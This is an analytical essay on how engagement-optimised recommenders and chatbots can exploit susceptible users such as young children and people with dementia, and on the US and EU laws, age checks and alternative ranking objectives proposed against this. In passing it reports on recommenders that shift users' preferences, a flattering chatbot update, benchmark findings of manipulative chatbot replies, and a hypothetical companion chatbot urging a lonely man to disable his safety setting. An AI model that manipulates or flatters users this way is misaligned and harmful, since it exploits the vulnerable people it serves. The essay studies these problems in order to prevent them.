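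In free speech disputes, companies rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats a platform's choices about what to include in a feed, and in what order, as protected expression. The majority left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond solely to user behaviour, without regard to independent content standards. A feed that ranked posts purely by predicted watch time would seem to fit that description. Meta (2025), in a lawsuit against California's law on personalised feeds, argued that its "expressive choices" affect all of its feeds. Courts may therefore have to examine what a recommender optimises before deciding how much protection it gets.

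A settlement avoids most of these questions because the company agrees to the terms. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it wasn't clear whether anyone, including the users affected, could challenge Meta's deal in court. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that some of the terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California rule on like counts that resembles a term Meta accepted.

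Jeff Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement gets around the Constitution by jawboning, in which officials pressure a company into restricting speech that they could not lawfully restrict themselves. Meta had warned that it might face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so it was under pressure to agree. Kosseff adds that Meta cannot give up its users' rights for them. The settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers' exposure to material on subjects such as eating disorders, which could remove helpful information as well as harmful material. Checking ages may also make it harder for adults to use the services anonymously.

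Kosseff's argument is strongest against the terms that concern particular subjects. It is weaker against the daily limit, the pauses and the night block, which restrict how much a teenager can read but apply whatever the subject. The pressure on Meta also came from a lawsuit that a judge had allowed to reach trial, where Meta could have defended itself. In the 2024 case that Kosseff cites, by contrast, a New York regulator had allegedly threatened companies for doing business with the National Rifle Association. But if settlements are the only way to obtain such terms, the terms will bind only the companies that agree to them. Those on feeds will probably be the mildest, because companies have the best legal defence and the most to lose there.

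## Objectives that do not pay for exploitation

Meta's settlement limits how long teenagers can use its apps, but lets the company keep ranking posts by predicted engagement. Legislators and researchers have also proposed changing the ranking itself. An objective is protective if exploiting a susceptible user does not raise the system's score. Training then does not push the system towards exploitation.

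The invented service used to test these proposals has 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible. Every user watches the plain cartoon (A) for 10 minutes. Susceptible users watch the disguised advertisement (B) for 16 minutes, and everyone else watches it for 6. A is worth +5 to a susceptible user and B is worth −5. Software that ranks by each user's predicted watch time shows B to the 20 susceptible users.

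| Change to the objective | What the 20 susceptible users see | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Rank without personal data | A, unless over 40% of all users are susceptible | Laws in two US states, both under challenge in court |
| Subtract a penalty for lost value | A, if the penalty is large enough | Platforms subtract for predicted complaints, but apparently not for lost value |
| Screen items, then choose from what passes | A, if the screen catches B | Tested on invented dementia patients; parents can already approve videos by hand |
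| Penalise changes in users' preferences | B | Simulated |
| Give no credit for gains that come from changing the user | B | Theory and simple simulations |
| Rank by considered judgement | Depends on who judges | Surveys of users are in use; parents' ratings are mostly an idea |
| Score the worst-off group | A if the score is value, but probably B if it is minutes | Only proposed for this purpose |

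### Ranking without personal data

Without personal data, software can't score an item differently for each user, so the natural choice is to rank items by their average score across all users. In the example, everyone then sees A, and the operator loses about 1.2% of its viewing time.

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that push feeds for minors in this direction. California's law, SB 976, restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that select or prioritise media shared by users based on information about the user or the user's device. An operator needs a parent's consent to give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include search results, posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see, and the next item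 in a creator's series if it doesn't play automatically.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar definition. Under the state's final rules, the Act applies to platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds, measured over any six-month period (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). The definition generally excludes chronological feeds and sources the user chose to follow (ZwillGen, *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026), so a child who follows an unboxing channel can still receive everything it posts.

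Both definitions also cover only media that users generate or share. A preschool app that shows its own cartoons or games would seem to fall outside them, however it ranks its content. And if a parent agrees to the personalised feed, the original objective applies again.

California lets operators take a user's age into account even in the non-personalised feed that parents can choose as the default. This helps keep adult material away from children, but it can also lead the feed to favour B for them using no information except their age. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 users are young children, including all 20 of the susceptible users. B averages 6.2 minutes across all users and loses to A, but among young children it averages (20 × 16 + 10 × 6) ÷ 30 = 12.7 minutes, so it wins when the feed is ranked for them as a group.

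As with COPPA's limits on data, the protection also fails on a service made for young children, where most users may be susceptible.

### Where the two laws stand

The Ninth Circuit allowed most of SB 976 to take effect in September 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges to the rules on feeds. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block those rules. Later that month he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, finding that the companies had not shown complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)).

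The companies took their request to the Ninth Circuit in September (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026), and the state filed its defence in October (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, operators in California must also follow the state's rules for working out whether a user is a minor, so they will no longer be able to rely on not knowing a user's age.

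New York's rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. The trade group NetChoice sued to block them on 23 November 2026, arguing that the rules interfere with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults who want personalised feeds. The state replies that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)).

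Davila's reasoning matters for other protective objectives because he considered what the companies' software optimises. Each company said that its feed expresses a message, roughly that the user will find this content interesting. Davila answered that the software predicts what is interesting from the user's data, so the companies don't decide this themselves, and the result is "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a company that shows someone many cat videos hasn't concluded that cats are good. He was also unpersuaded that employees' decision to maximise engagement was a message.

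He treated content moderation differently. When a company writes a rule against hate speech and removes posts that break it, people at the company have judged the content, and SB 976 leaves them free to do so. If higher courts agree, a company that ranks videos by its own published view of what is good for children might have a stronger free speech defence than one that ranks them by watch time. But the ruling is preliminary, and the Supreme Court has not said which kinds of ranking are protected as speech.

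### Subtracting a penalty

An operator could keep personalisation but make harm count against an item:

score = minutes − w × lost value

An item's score is the minutes of engagement it produces minus w times the lost value. Lost value is how much worse off the item leaves the user than the best alternative would, and w is the number of minutes the operator is willing to give up to avoid one unit of that loss. For a susceptible user, A produces 10 minutes and has the higher value, +5, so it has no lost value and scores 10. B produces 16 minutes but has a value of −5, a loss of 10, so it scores 16 − 10w. B scores lower than A when w is above 0.6.

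A smaller penalty still protects some people, because the software usually can't identify susceptible users with certainty. Assume that B does other users no harm beyond taking their attention. For a user whose probability of being susceptible is s, B's expected score is 6 + 10s − 10ws, which is higher than A's only if s is above 0.4 ÷ (1 − w). Without a penalty, the threshold is 0.4. With a weight of 0.3, it rises to about 0.57, so the software would no longer give B to a group in which half the users are susceptible. It would still choose B on a children's app where 60% of users are susceptible.

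De Pasquale and colleagues discuss this kind of objective in connection with fairness. They favour adding a second goal to the score over strictly limiting every recommendation, because the system can then balance the two goals over time. They also warn that a one-time correction may not last, because continuing feedback between users and software can bring the problem back. In the example, the makers of B might improve it until it holds susceptible users for 20 minutes. The weight would then have to exceed 1, and an operator that had set it at 0.7 would be exploiting those users again without changing anything.

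X's penalties for predicted complaints probably do little for users who don't recognise persuasion, since they seldom have a reason to complain. A penalty for lost value avoids this problem only if someone can measure the loss. If the operator's measure captures half of the loss, the penalty's weight must exceed 1.2 instead of 0.6.

### Screening items first

Another approach is for the software to remove every item that fails a test before it considers how long an item would hold a user's attention, then pick from the rest. If the test rules out items that leave the user worse off, the software removes B, however many extra minutes she would spend on it.

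SafeScreen, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in April 2026, works this way. It was designed for vulnerable users in general, but they tested it on dementia care, where staff may use videos to prompt memories. It starts from a profile of the person's interests, abilities and sensitivities, and handles each request in several steps:

1. A language model judges how risky the request is. Riskier requests need a carer's approval.
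2. The software retrieves three to five candidate videos from a site such as YouTube.
3. The language model writes five or six questions based on the profile, such as whether a video about cars contains sudden loud noises.
4. A second system answers the questions from the sound and images in the first five minutes of a video, noting the times at which it found the evidence.
5. The language model approves or rejects the video. SafeScreen shows the first video that passes and doesn't rank the others.

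Zhao and colleagues ran 90 requests on behalf of 30 invented patients. SafeScreen checked an average of 1.35 videos for simple and moderate requests and 2.05 for the riskiest. The video it chose was YouTube's top search result in 20.6% of cases where the first video passed, and in 7.1% of cases where it checked more than one. They conclude that SafeScreen filters out engagement-optimised content 80% to 93% of the time.

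That conclusion is too strong. Even when the first video passed and SafeScreen had rejected nothing, its choice differed from YouTube's top result about four times in five. Something other than the safety check must explain those differences, perhaps the way SafeScreen rewords the request before searching. The study also doesn't report how often YouTube's top result would have been unsuitable for the patient, so we can't tell how much harm the screening prevented.

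The evidence on the quality of SafeScreen's decisions is better but limited. A language model rated how well the decisions followed from the evidence, giving them 4.42 out of 5 across all the requests. Two researchers with a background in dementia care checked 18 of them and gave an average of 3.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested SafeScreen's safety with real patients, that it can miss anything after the first five minutes of a video, and that such close analysis is expensive.

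The software's questions mostly concern distress, such as whether a video shows an emergency. Someone would have to add a question about selling, and if a video's maker hid a payment, the video might contain no sign of it for the software to find.

SafeScreen's decision not to rank the videos that pass may be more important than it looks. Suppose a catalogue has 900 videos like A and 100 like B, and the screen catches 95 of the 100. If the software then picks at random from the remaining 905, a susceptible user has about a 0.6% chance of getting one like B. If it ranks them by her predicted watch time, the five that the screen missed go to the top. Ranking by engagement favours the screen's mistakes, so even a screen that catches 95% of videos like B may protect her very little.

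The simplest filter is to have a parent approve videos one at a time, as YouTube Kids allows. This keeps out whatever the parent recognises as a problem, but few parents have time to approve enough videos to replace a feed.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Two proposals deal with software that raises engagement by changing what users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, whose simulated long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes to make them easier to serve, also tested a remedy. In outline, it was:

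score = engagement − w × preference shift

A recommender can be trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The shift is the difference between the preferences users develop under that recommender and those they would have developed under one the designers consider safe. The comparison is needed because people's tastes change anyway, and penalising all change would discourage a recommender from introducing users to new interests such as jazz. In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. A real operator would have to estimate how users would have changed without its recommendations and choose which recommender counts as safe.

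Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive to change the user instead of penalising the change. R(a, U) is the reward from recommendation a when the user is in state U. Ordinary long-horizon training maximises R(a, U(a)), where U(a) is the state that the recommendation produces. Their objective replaces this with R(a, U(a₀)), where a₀ is a neutral default, so the software is rewarded only for what the user would have done if it had not changed her.

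To extend the example, suppose that five sessions of B would turn an ordinary user into a susceptible one. Each of those sessions would hold the user for 4 minutes less than A, a total loss of 20 minutes. Afterwards, B would hold the user for 16 minutes a session instead of A's 10, so the operator would make up the loss by the fourth session and gain from then on. Ordinary long-horizon training would reward this plan. The objective proposed by Farquhar and colleagues would still credit B with only the 6 minutes for which it held the unchanged user, so the plan would never make up the loss.

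But neither proposal helps the 20 users who are already susceptible. B holds them for 16 minutes without changing their preferences, so there is no shift to penalise or gain to disregard. Software could also still change users by accident without an incentive to do so. And calculating what an unchanged user would have done requires a causal model of how recommendations affect people, which no operator is known to have for young children.

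### Asking for a considered judgement

Operators could also rank items by what people think of them on reflection, instead of optimising for behaviour. Each item's score would be the predicted answer to a question such as "Was this worth your time?", which the software would learn to predict from survey responses.

The best public evidence on alternatives to ranking by engagement alone comes from the 2024 workshop paper *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention, and that adding quality measures and surveys about individual items can improve it further. Few users use their feed controls, but the choices of those who do agree well with the surveys. Changes to ranking seldom affected satisfaction or wellbeing enough to show up in a typical experiment.

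These results give operators a commercial reason to use surveys, at least for adults, but they don't show that surveys protect susceptible users. A platform that uses surveys because they improve retention will presumably stop using them where they don't, and people who can't resist a product may be the easiest to retain.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts that the engagement algorithm had chosen for them and about posts from a chronological feed. The users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen. Even for adults, ranking by what users said they wanted produced a different feed from ranking by engagement. It had fewer angry and partisan posts, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

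YouTube told the California court that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". This is a better goal than watch time, but it is hard to train for. De Pasquale and colleagues note that data on long-term satisfaction are sparse and arrive late.

It is unclear who can judge a video on behalf of a four-year-old. She can point to a smiling face after watching, but she may enjoy an unboxing video precisely because she thinks it is a show rather than an advert. If the system optimises for her answer, it could easily favour that video. An adult's refund request is a useful sign of later regret, but a preschooler is unlikely to connect a disappointing toy with the video that made her want it.

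A parent can make that connection. If parents rate A at +5 and B at −5, software that goes by their ratings chooses A. But parents see only a little of what their children watch, and parents in Chile often misjudged which advertisements their children could recognise. Parents who rate videos may also be those who already supervise their children closely, so children who watch alone would have the fewest ratings. An operator could avoid this bias by paying trained reviewers to rate a sample of videos for every child.

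A carer who rates content for an adult with dementia may notice a sales pitch that he misses, but may also dislike a programme he has every right to enjoy. One answer is to ask him what he liked and ask the carer only about money, deception and distress.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem begins before anyone writes a survey. Designers usually choose the goal, test the system on existing data and then measure how users behave, so users can respond only to what the designers thought to measure. Ekstrand and colleagues propose that users and others affected by a system should help set its goals and decide how to evaluate it. They note that developers have adapted recommenders for children and for people with different cognitive abilities, but have seldom directly involved those people or others who know their needs.

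If a parent or preschool teacher helped a team choose its objective, they might well ask what happens when a child can't tell that a video is an advertisement. This is a reason to change who makes the decision, but it doesn't show that the resulting objective would exploit fewer people. Children can tell designers a lot about what they enjoy and what frightens them, but they can't report persuasion they haven't noticed.

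### Scoring the worst-off group

An average can hide harm to 20 people among 1,000. One remedy is to divide users into groups, score each group separately and judge the system by its lowest score:

score = the lowest group average

This works in the example only if the operator measures value. Suppose A is worth +5 to everyone. If everyone gets A, the lowest group score is +5. Giving B to the susceptible users lowers it to −5, so the operator chooses A.

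The rule fails if the operator measures minutes instead. If everyone gets A, both groups average 10 minutes. If the susceptible users get B, they average 16 minutes and the others still average 10, so the users being exploited appear to be the best served. The lowest score is 10 either way, and an operator that breaks the tie by total viewing time would choose B.

Research on fairness in recommender systems often concerns underserved users. De Pasquale and colleagues describe groups for whom a model's predictions are less accurate, so they get poorer recommendations and engage less. Low engagement is a sensible warning sign for these users, but susceptible users may engage more than anyone else. An operator could therefore adopt a fairness rule based on engagement in good faith and never notice that its system exploits susceptible users.

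Scoring the worst-off group by value can rule out items that harm a small group but raise average value. For example, a third item, C, that the operator must show to everyone or no one might be worth +6 to the 980 ordinary users and −5 to the 20 susceptible ones. Its average value would be 5.78, compared with 5 for A, so an operator that maximised average value would choose C, while one that protected the worst-off group would not.

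The rule can also deprive users of large benefits. If C were worth +50 to ordinary users and +4 to susceptible ones, the operator would still have to reject it, although it harmed nobody. A less strict rule would set a floor, letting the operator maximise average value, or even minutes, as long as no group's average value fell below zero. This would rule out B for the susceptible users and the first version of C, but allow the second.

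Group averages can still mislead if the groups are badly chosen. If the 20 susceptible users are in a group with 80 others who get A, the group's average value is +3, which is above a floor of zero, even when all 20 are harmed.

### Written rules for chatbots

Chatbot developers have tried to change the objective differently, by writing down how a model should behave and training it to comply. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships and support. Under the Model Spec, models should also support all users' ties to other people.

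Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. It also says Claude should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but under the constitution Claude should still adjust its replies if it seems to be talking to a child.

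These rules describe a protective objective well, but their effect depends on how training turns them into a score. A developer can have people or another model grade replies against the rules, then reward the replies that score well. If the developer also rewards users' approval, the outcome depends on how the two rewards are weighted, as with w in the penalty formula. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is an example of how that balance can go wrong.

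Tests suggest that training can improve compliance considerably. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI reported testing models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. It did so before it added the rules for teenagers, so the result doesn't show how well the model follows those rules.

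In *DarkBench*, an independent test of an earlier generation of models, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models check the replies for manipulative design, including attempts to keep users by posing as a friend. They found it in about half the replies. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is better evidence that manipulative replies were common without targeted training than of how current products behave.

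Neither test shows whether a model treats susceptible users differently, since an average such as 97% can hide failures concentrated in a small group. A better test would adapt Williams and colleagues' method by giving the model pairs of conversations that differ only in a sign of susceptibility, such as a young child's spelling or a mention of memory loss. The developer would then report the difference between the two sets of replies alongside the average. The test would be cheap to run and could cover any sign of susceptibility the developer thought to include.

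## Deciding which users to protect

A developer testing a chatbot can invent susceptible and non-susceptible users, but an operator that wants to protect only the susceptible people among its real users has to infer who they are. The same inference would let the operator exploit them. If a model can detect from someone's typing that he is probably confused, the operator could use that information to keep scam advertisements away from him or to sell scammers access to him.

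Privacy law restricts the data such a model needs. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives special protection to health data, which probably includes an inference that someone has dementia. An operator will often need the person's explicit consent to make that inference, and a person with dementia may be unable to give it. CIPL (2026), an industry-backed think tank on privacy, argues that any law that protects consumers by categories such as age or health could conflict with these limits.

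One argument for identifying vulnerable users is that the operator's software has often done so already. Feeds adapted within a single session to test accounts that behaved like children. If software already responds to a user's weakness, it seems perverse to forbid the operator to use the same knowledge to protect that user. But a field marked "probably has dementia" can leak, and some advertisers would pay for it, whereas outsiders can't easily read the same pattern in a ranking model.

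### The cost of wrong guesses

Suppose the invented service with 1,000 users has a detector that flags 90% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other users | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All users | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are right. Other users outnumber susceptible ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces a lot of wrong flags. On a preschool app where 600 of 1,000 users are susceptible, the same detector would flag 540 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so 96% of its flags would be right.

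Whether 27% is good enough depends on how the operator treats flagged users. The disguised advertisement (B) leaves a susceptible user 10 points worse off than the cartoon (A). If the operator stops showing B to flagged users, 18 people benefit and the other 49 lose nothing, because the software would not have shown them B anyway.

Other safeguards are a nuisance to people who don't need them. Suppose a safeguard helps each susceptible user it reaches by 10 points and harms every other user it reaches by c points. The net benefit is then 180 − 49c points if it applies only to flagged users, and 200 − 980c points if it applies to everyone.

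| Safeguard | Assumed cost to each other user (c) | Total value if applied to flagged users | Total value if applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearer exit button | 0.01 | 179.5 | 190.2 |
| An extra confirmation before every purchase | 1 | 131 | −780 |
| No purchases without a guardian's approval | 5 | −65 | −4,700 |

On these numbers, protecting everyone is the better choice only if the safeguard takes no more than about 0.02 points from each of the other users. Protecting only flagged users is worthwhile up to a loss of about 3.7 points, above which even a targeted safeguard does more harm than good. Higher stakes would change the answer, since someone who loses his savings to a scam loses far more than 10 points.

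The totals also leave out the harm of running the detector on all 1,000 people. If each of them loses a tenth of a point in privacy from being profiled, protecting everyone becomes the better choice for any safeguard with a burden of less than about 0.13 points.

A detector this imprecise would still be very useful to a fraudster. If he obtained the 67 names, the chance that each person he contacted was susceptible would rise from 2% to 27%, and contacting the 49 who weren't susceptible would take him little effort. Keeping a list can therefore be dangerous even when it is too inaccurate to justify restricting anyone.

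### Checking users' ages

Age is the sign of susceptibility that regulators have tried hardest to measure. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, distinguish four approaches:

- **Verification** checks a date of birth against an identity document or official record.
- **Estimation** predicts age from a face, a voice or the way someone moves.
- **Inference** works from other facts about a person. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* lists school year, electoral enrolment, past transactions and patterns of device use.
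- **Parental control** relies on a parent to set up or approve the child's access.

According to *Part D* (2025) of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government funded, the best systems for estimating age from a face were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. In 2014, the best software in a test by NIST, the US standards agency, was wrong by 4.3 years, though it was tested on different pictures.

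Software that misestimates age by 18 months can still tell a five-year-old from an adult, but it can misjudge users close to a legal age threshold. At a gate for users aged 13 and over, the systems in the Australian trial wrongly turned away 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds, the trade publication Biometric Update reported. Operators can add a buffer, for instance by admitting people to an adult service only if they look at least 21 and asking the rest for a document. In a NIST test with a buffer age of 25, the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A larger buffer lets fewer children through but requires more young adults to show a document.

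Less intrusive methods tend to be less accurate. *A-GE* (2026) describes a system that uses motion-sensor readings to judge whether someone is above an age limit. It was right 83.6% of the time after three seconds and 87.7% after six.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, re-analysed the trial's data and concluded that one recommended system would treat more than 40% of ten-year-olds as over 16. It also found no evidence on how well the systems work for disabled people. The best systems did well, but a law that requires age checks without setting an accuracy standard could also allow systems this weak, so it may achieve little.

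Even a perfect age check can miss young children. If a father proves his age and then hands his tablet to his five-year-old, the app will treat the child as an adult. The legal thresholds of 13, 15, 16 or 18 also don't match any age at which children come to understand persuasion.

In the United States, age checks created a legal problem of their own. A check may collect a child's data before any parent has consented, so a tool for protecting children could itself trigger duties under COPPA, a situation the law firm Pillsbury calls somewhat paradoxical. The FTC discussed the problem at a workshop on 28 January 2026. On 25 February it issued a policy statement, which Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement as new compliance obligations take effect* (2026) summarises. The FTC will not take action against general or mixed-audience services that collect children's data without parental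 consent solely to check ages. In return, operators must:

- use the data for nothing else, and delete it once they have finished
- explain the collection in their privacy policy and keep the data secure
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate
- get written promises from any outside company that handles the data

The FTC addresses the worry about exploitation by banning other uses, but outsiders can rarely see whether a company obeys the ban. The policy doesn't cover services made mainly for children, which must treat every user as a child anyway. It stays in effect until the FTC amends the COPPA rule or withdraws the statement, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The FTC has said it will review the rule. An operator that checks ages may also gain actual knowledge that a user is a child, which triggers COPPA's other duties.

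Chatbot companies have begun predicting ages too. In January 2026, OpenAI started to predict which ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly treated as teenagers can restore the ordinary settings by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so mistaking even 1% of adults for teenagers would put millions of people through that check.

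Age assurance doesn't protect adults with undiagnosed dementia. Thongbue Wongbandue, who was waiting for a dementia screening when he died, would have passed any of these checks because he was an adult. Lawmakers could add an upper age limit, but it would restrict many people who don't need protection. When researchers posing as a fictitious government agency contacted people in their eighties, most didn't engage. An upper limit would also miss a 55-year-old with early frontotemporal dementia.

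### Judging the practice instead of the person

Under European consumer law, authorities don't have to identify individual vulnerable users, because they judge a practice by its effect on a group. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally sets the standard as the average consumer, who is reasonably observant and careful. If a company aims the practice at a particular group, authorities judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. They do the same if the practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", provided that the company could have foreseen this.

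An inspector can apply this test by looking at the product, without data about its users. In May 2024, the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million over *Fortnite*, partly because the game urged children to buy things with phrases such as "Get it now". The authority didn't have to show which players were children or that any particular child had given in. Epic disputed the findings.

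The word "only" weakens the test. A feed that affects everyone somewhat, but confused people much more, may not count as distorting only confused people's behaviour. An authority could answer that personalisation has in effect aimed the worst items at them. The company would probably say it could not have foreseen what its software learned, but that argument becomes less convincing as research accumulates.

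Two newer laws and two proposals add to this directive.

| European rule | What it does for susceptible users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security | Applies since 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely | Applies since February 2025 |
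| EU KIDS Act | Sets minimum ages for accounts and design rules for feeds, games and chatbots | Proposed 17 September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Would replace the 2005 directive and add rules on deceptive and addictive design | Proposed 11 November 2026 |

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but doesn't oblige them to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. Enforcement of the Act has produced mostly preliminary findings so far. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists one against Meta over children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook, one against TikTok over addictive design, and others against four pornography sites. The European Commission has also opened proceedings against Snapchat. The TikTok finding covers autoplay, infinite scroll and the recommender system, and the Commission expressed concern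 about vulnerable adults as well as minors.

The AI Act's ban fits the problem most closely, because it covers systems that distort a vulnerable person's behaviour even if the operator didn't intend the exploitation. But the ban requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover a child's request for a $60 doll, and no regulator appears to have used it against an engagement objective yet.

The Digital Fairness Act would widen the idea of vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, such as a recent bereavement, and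 not only from belonging to a category. They also point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". That would make clear that the fairness rules apply to designs that keep people scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the case against changing the test, which is that the existing tests are flexible and new ones would create legal uncertainty. The research project DSA Observatory (2026) wanted to go further than the Commission did, by making it an explicit breach of a company's professional duties to exploit the advantage its data and design give it over users.

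The proposal is weaker where it depends on knowing who is vulnerable. It would ban harmful personalised pricing for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only if the company knows with "reasonable certainty" that the customer belongs to one of these groups, and companies would have no duty to find out. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposed article on advertising does not include one. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply only a year after entering into force.

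A group standard helps an adult with undiagnosed dementia mainly after the harm has been done. An authority could find an advertisement for a false memory-loss cure unfair because of its effect on people worried about their memory, whether or not any of them has a diagnosis. But somebody has to notice the advertisement and complain, and the person it fooled is unlikely to. He benefits fully only if the threat of a fine stops companies from running such advertisements.

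### Safe settings for everyone

An operator doesn't have to identify vulnerable users if it protects every user the same way. It could verify all advertisers, confirm every purchase, keep the exit visible and stop its chatbots from claiming to be human. This approach does the most for people whose dementia nobody has noticed. Under these rules, the chatbot would have told Wongbandue that it wasn't human when he asked.

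Some rules let companies choose between safe settings and age checks. Lueks and colleagues explain that under a British code on children's data, a service that children are likely to use must either treat all its users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults. The EU KIDS Act's design rules would similarly apply by default, and a provider could drop them only for users it had established were over 18. Among other things, the rules would bar social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors through endless feeds, autoplay or rewards for returning regularly.

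The exemption leaves a serious gap for impaired adults. A man with undiagnosed dementia would lose the protections once he proved his age. The Digital Fairness Act's proposed ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces would protect him better, because it would apply to every company's website or app and to customers of every age.

The usual objection to universal protection is that it treats adults like children. Someone who enjoys autoplay, or wants a fictional character to stay in role, shouldn't have to give that up because it might mislead somebody else. Letting people change the settings answers much of this objection, but it also lets a company persuade susceptible users to switch their protection off. A companion chatbot could tell a lonely man that the safety setting was keeping them apart. The Digital Fairness Act would forbid companies from designing interfaces that undermine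 its digital rules, which could cover this tactic. For burdensome safeguards, it would also help if changing the setting took a deliberate step outside the conversation or feed.

Protections that users must switch on themselves, like the alternative feed in Meta's settlement, tend to miss those who need them most. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the EU's proposal but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users.

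### Privacy and children's right to take part

Privacy campaigners object most strongly to the age checks. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, argues that the proposal would put online services behind age gates and undermine the privacy of all users, including adults. Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, makes a similar complaint about the American KIDS Act, a separate bill. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for digital rights.

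Better technology can partly address this objection. A phone can estimate its owner's age from a photo without sending the photo anywhere, or store a credential that proves only that the owner is over 18. But adults without a suitable phone or document may still lose access, and everyone else has to trust that the system works as promised. Design rules that apply to all users avoid these problems, as long as the law doesn't exempt adults who prove their age.

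Age limits can also conflict with children's right to take part in public life. Lueks and colleagues warn that blocking social media may infringe children's rights to information, education and free expression. A 14-year-old with a rare illness, for example, may know others with the same illness only through a social network. The EU KIDS Act would let 13- and 14-year-olds use such services for up to an hour a day, through accounts their parents supervise. This compromise doesn't help a teenager whose parents refuse, or one who wants to go online for a reason he can't discuss with them.

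This objection is much weaker against rules on design. A child can still find information and talk to friends if the feed stops optimising for how long she stays. The objection also matters less for very young children, who take little part in public life through a video feed. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the proposal would let video platforms designed for younger children admit those aged 3 to 12 through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day, with recommendations and search turned off. The engagement objective would then no longer influence what a five-year-old sees next, but the videos could still contain disguised advertising. The minimum ages apply only to accounts, so children could still watch a site such as YouTube without logging in.

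The European Parliament and member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

Adults can sometimes arrange protection without anyone profiling them. American stockbrokers must ask customers to name a trusted person whom the firm may contact if it suspects exploitation. Similarly, a platform could let users choose, while in good health, who should be told about unusual spending and which restrictions that person may turn on. This respects users' freedom better than relying on an algorithmic estimate of their mental capacity. It works only if they name someone before they need help, which many people in the early stages of dementia will not have done.
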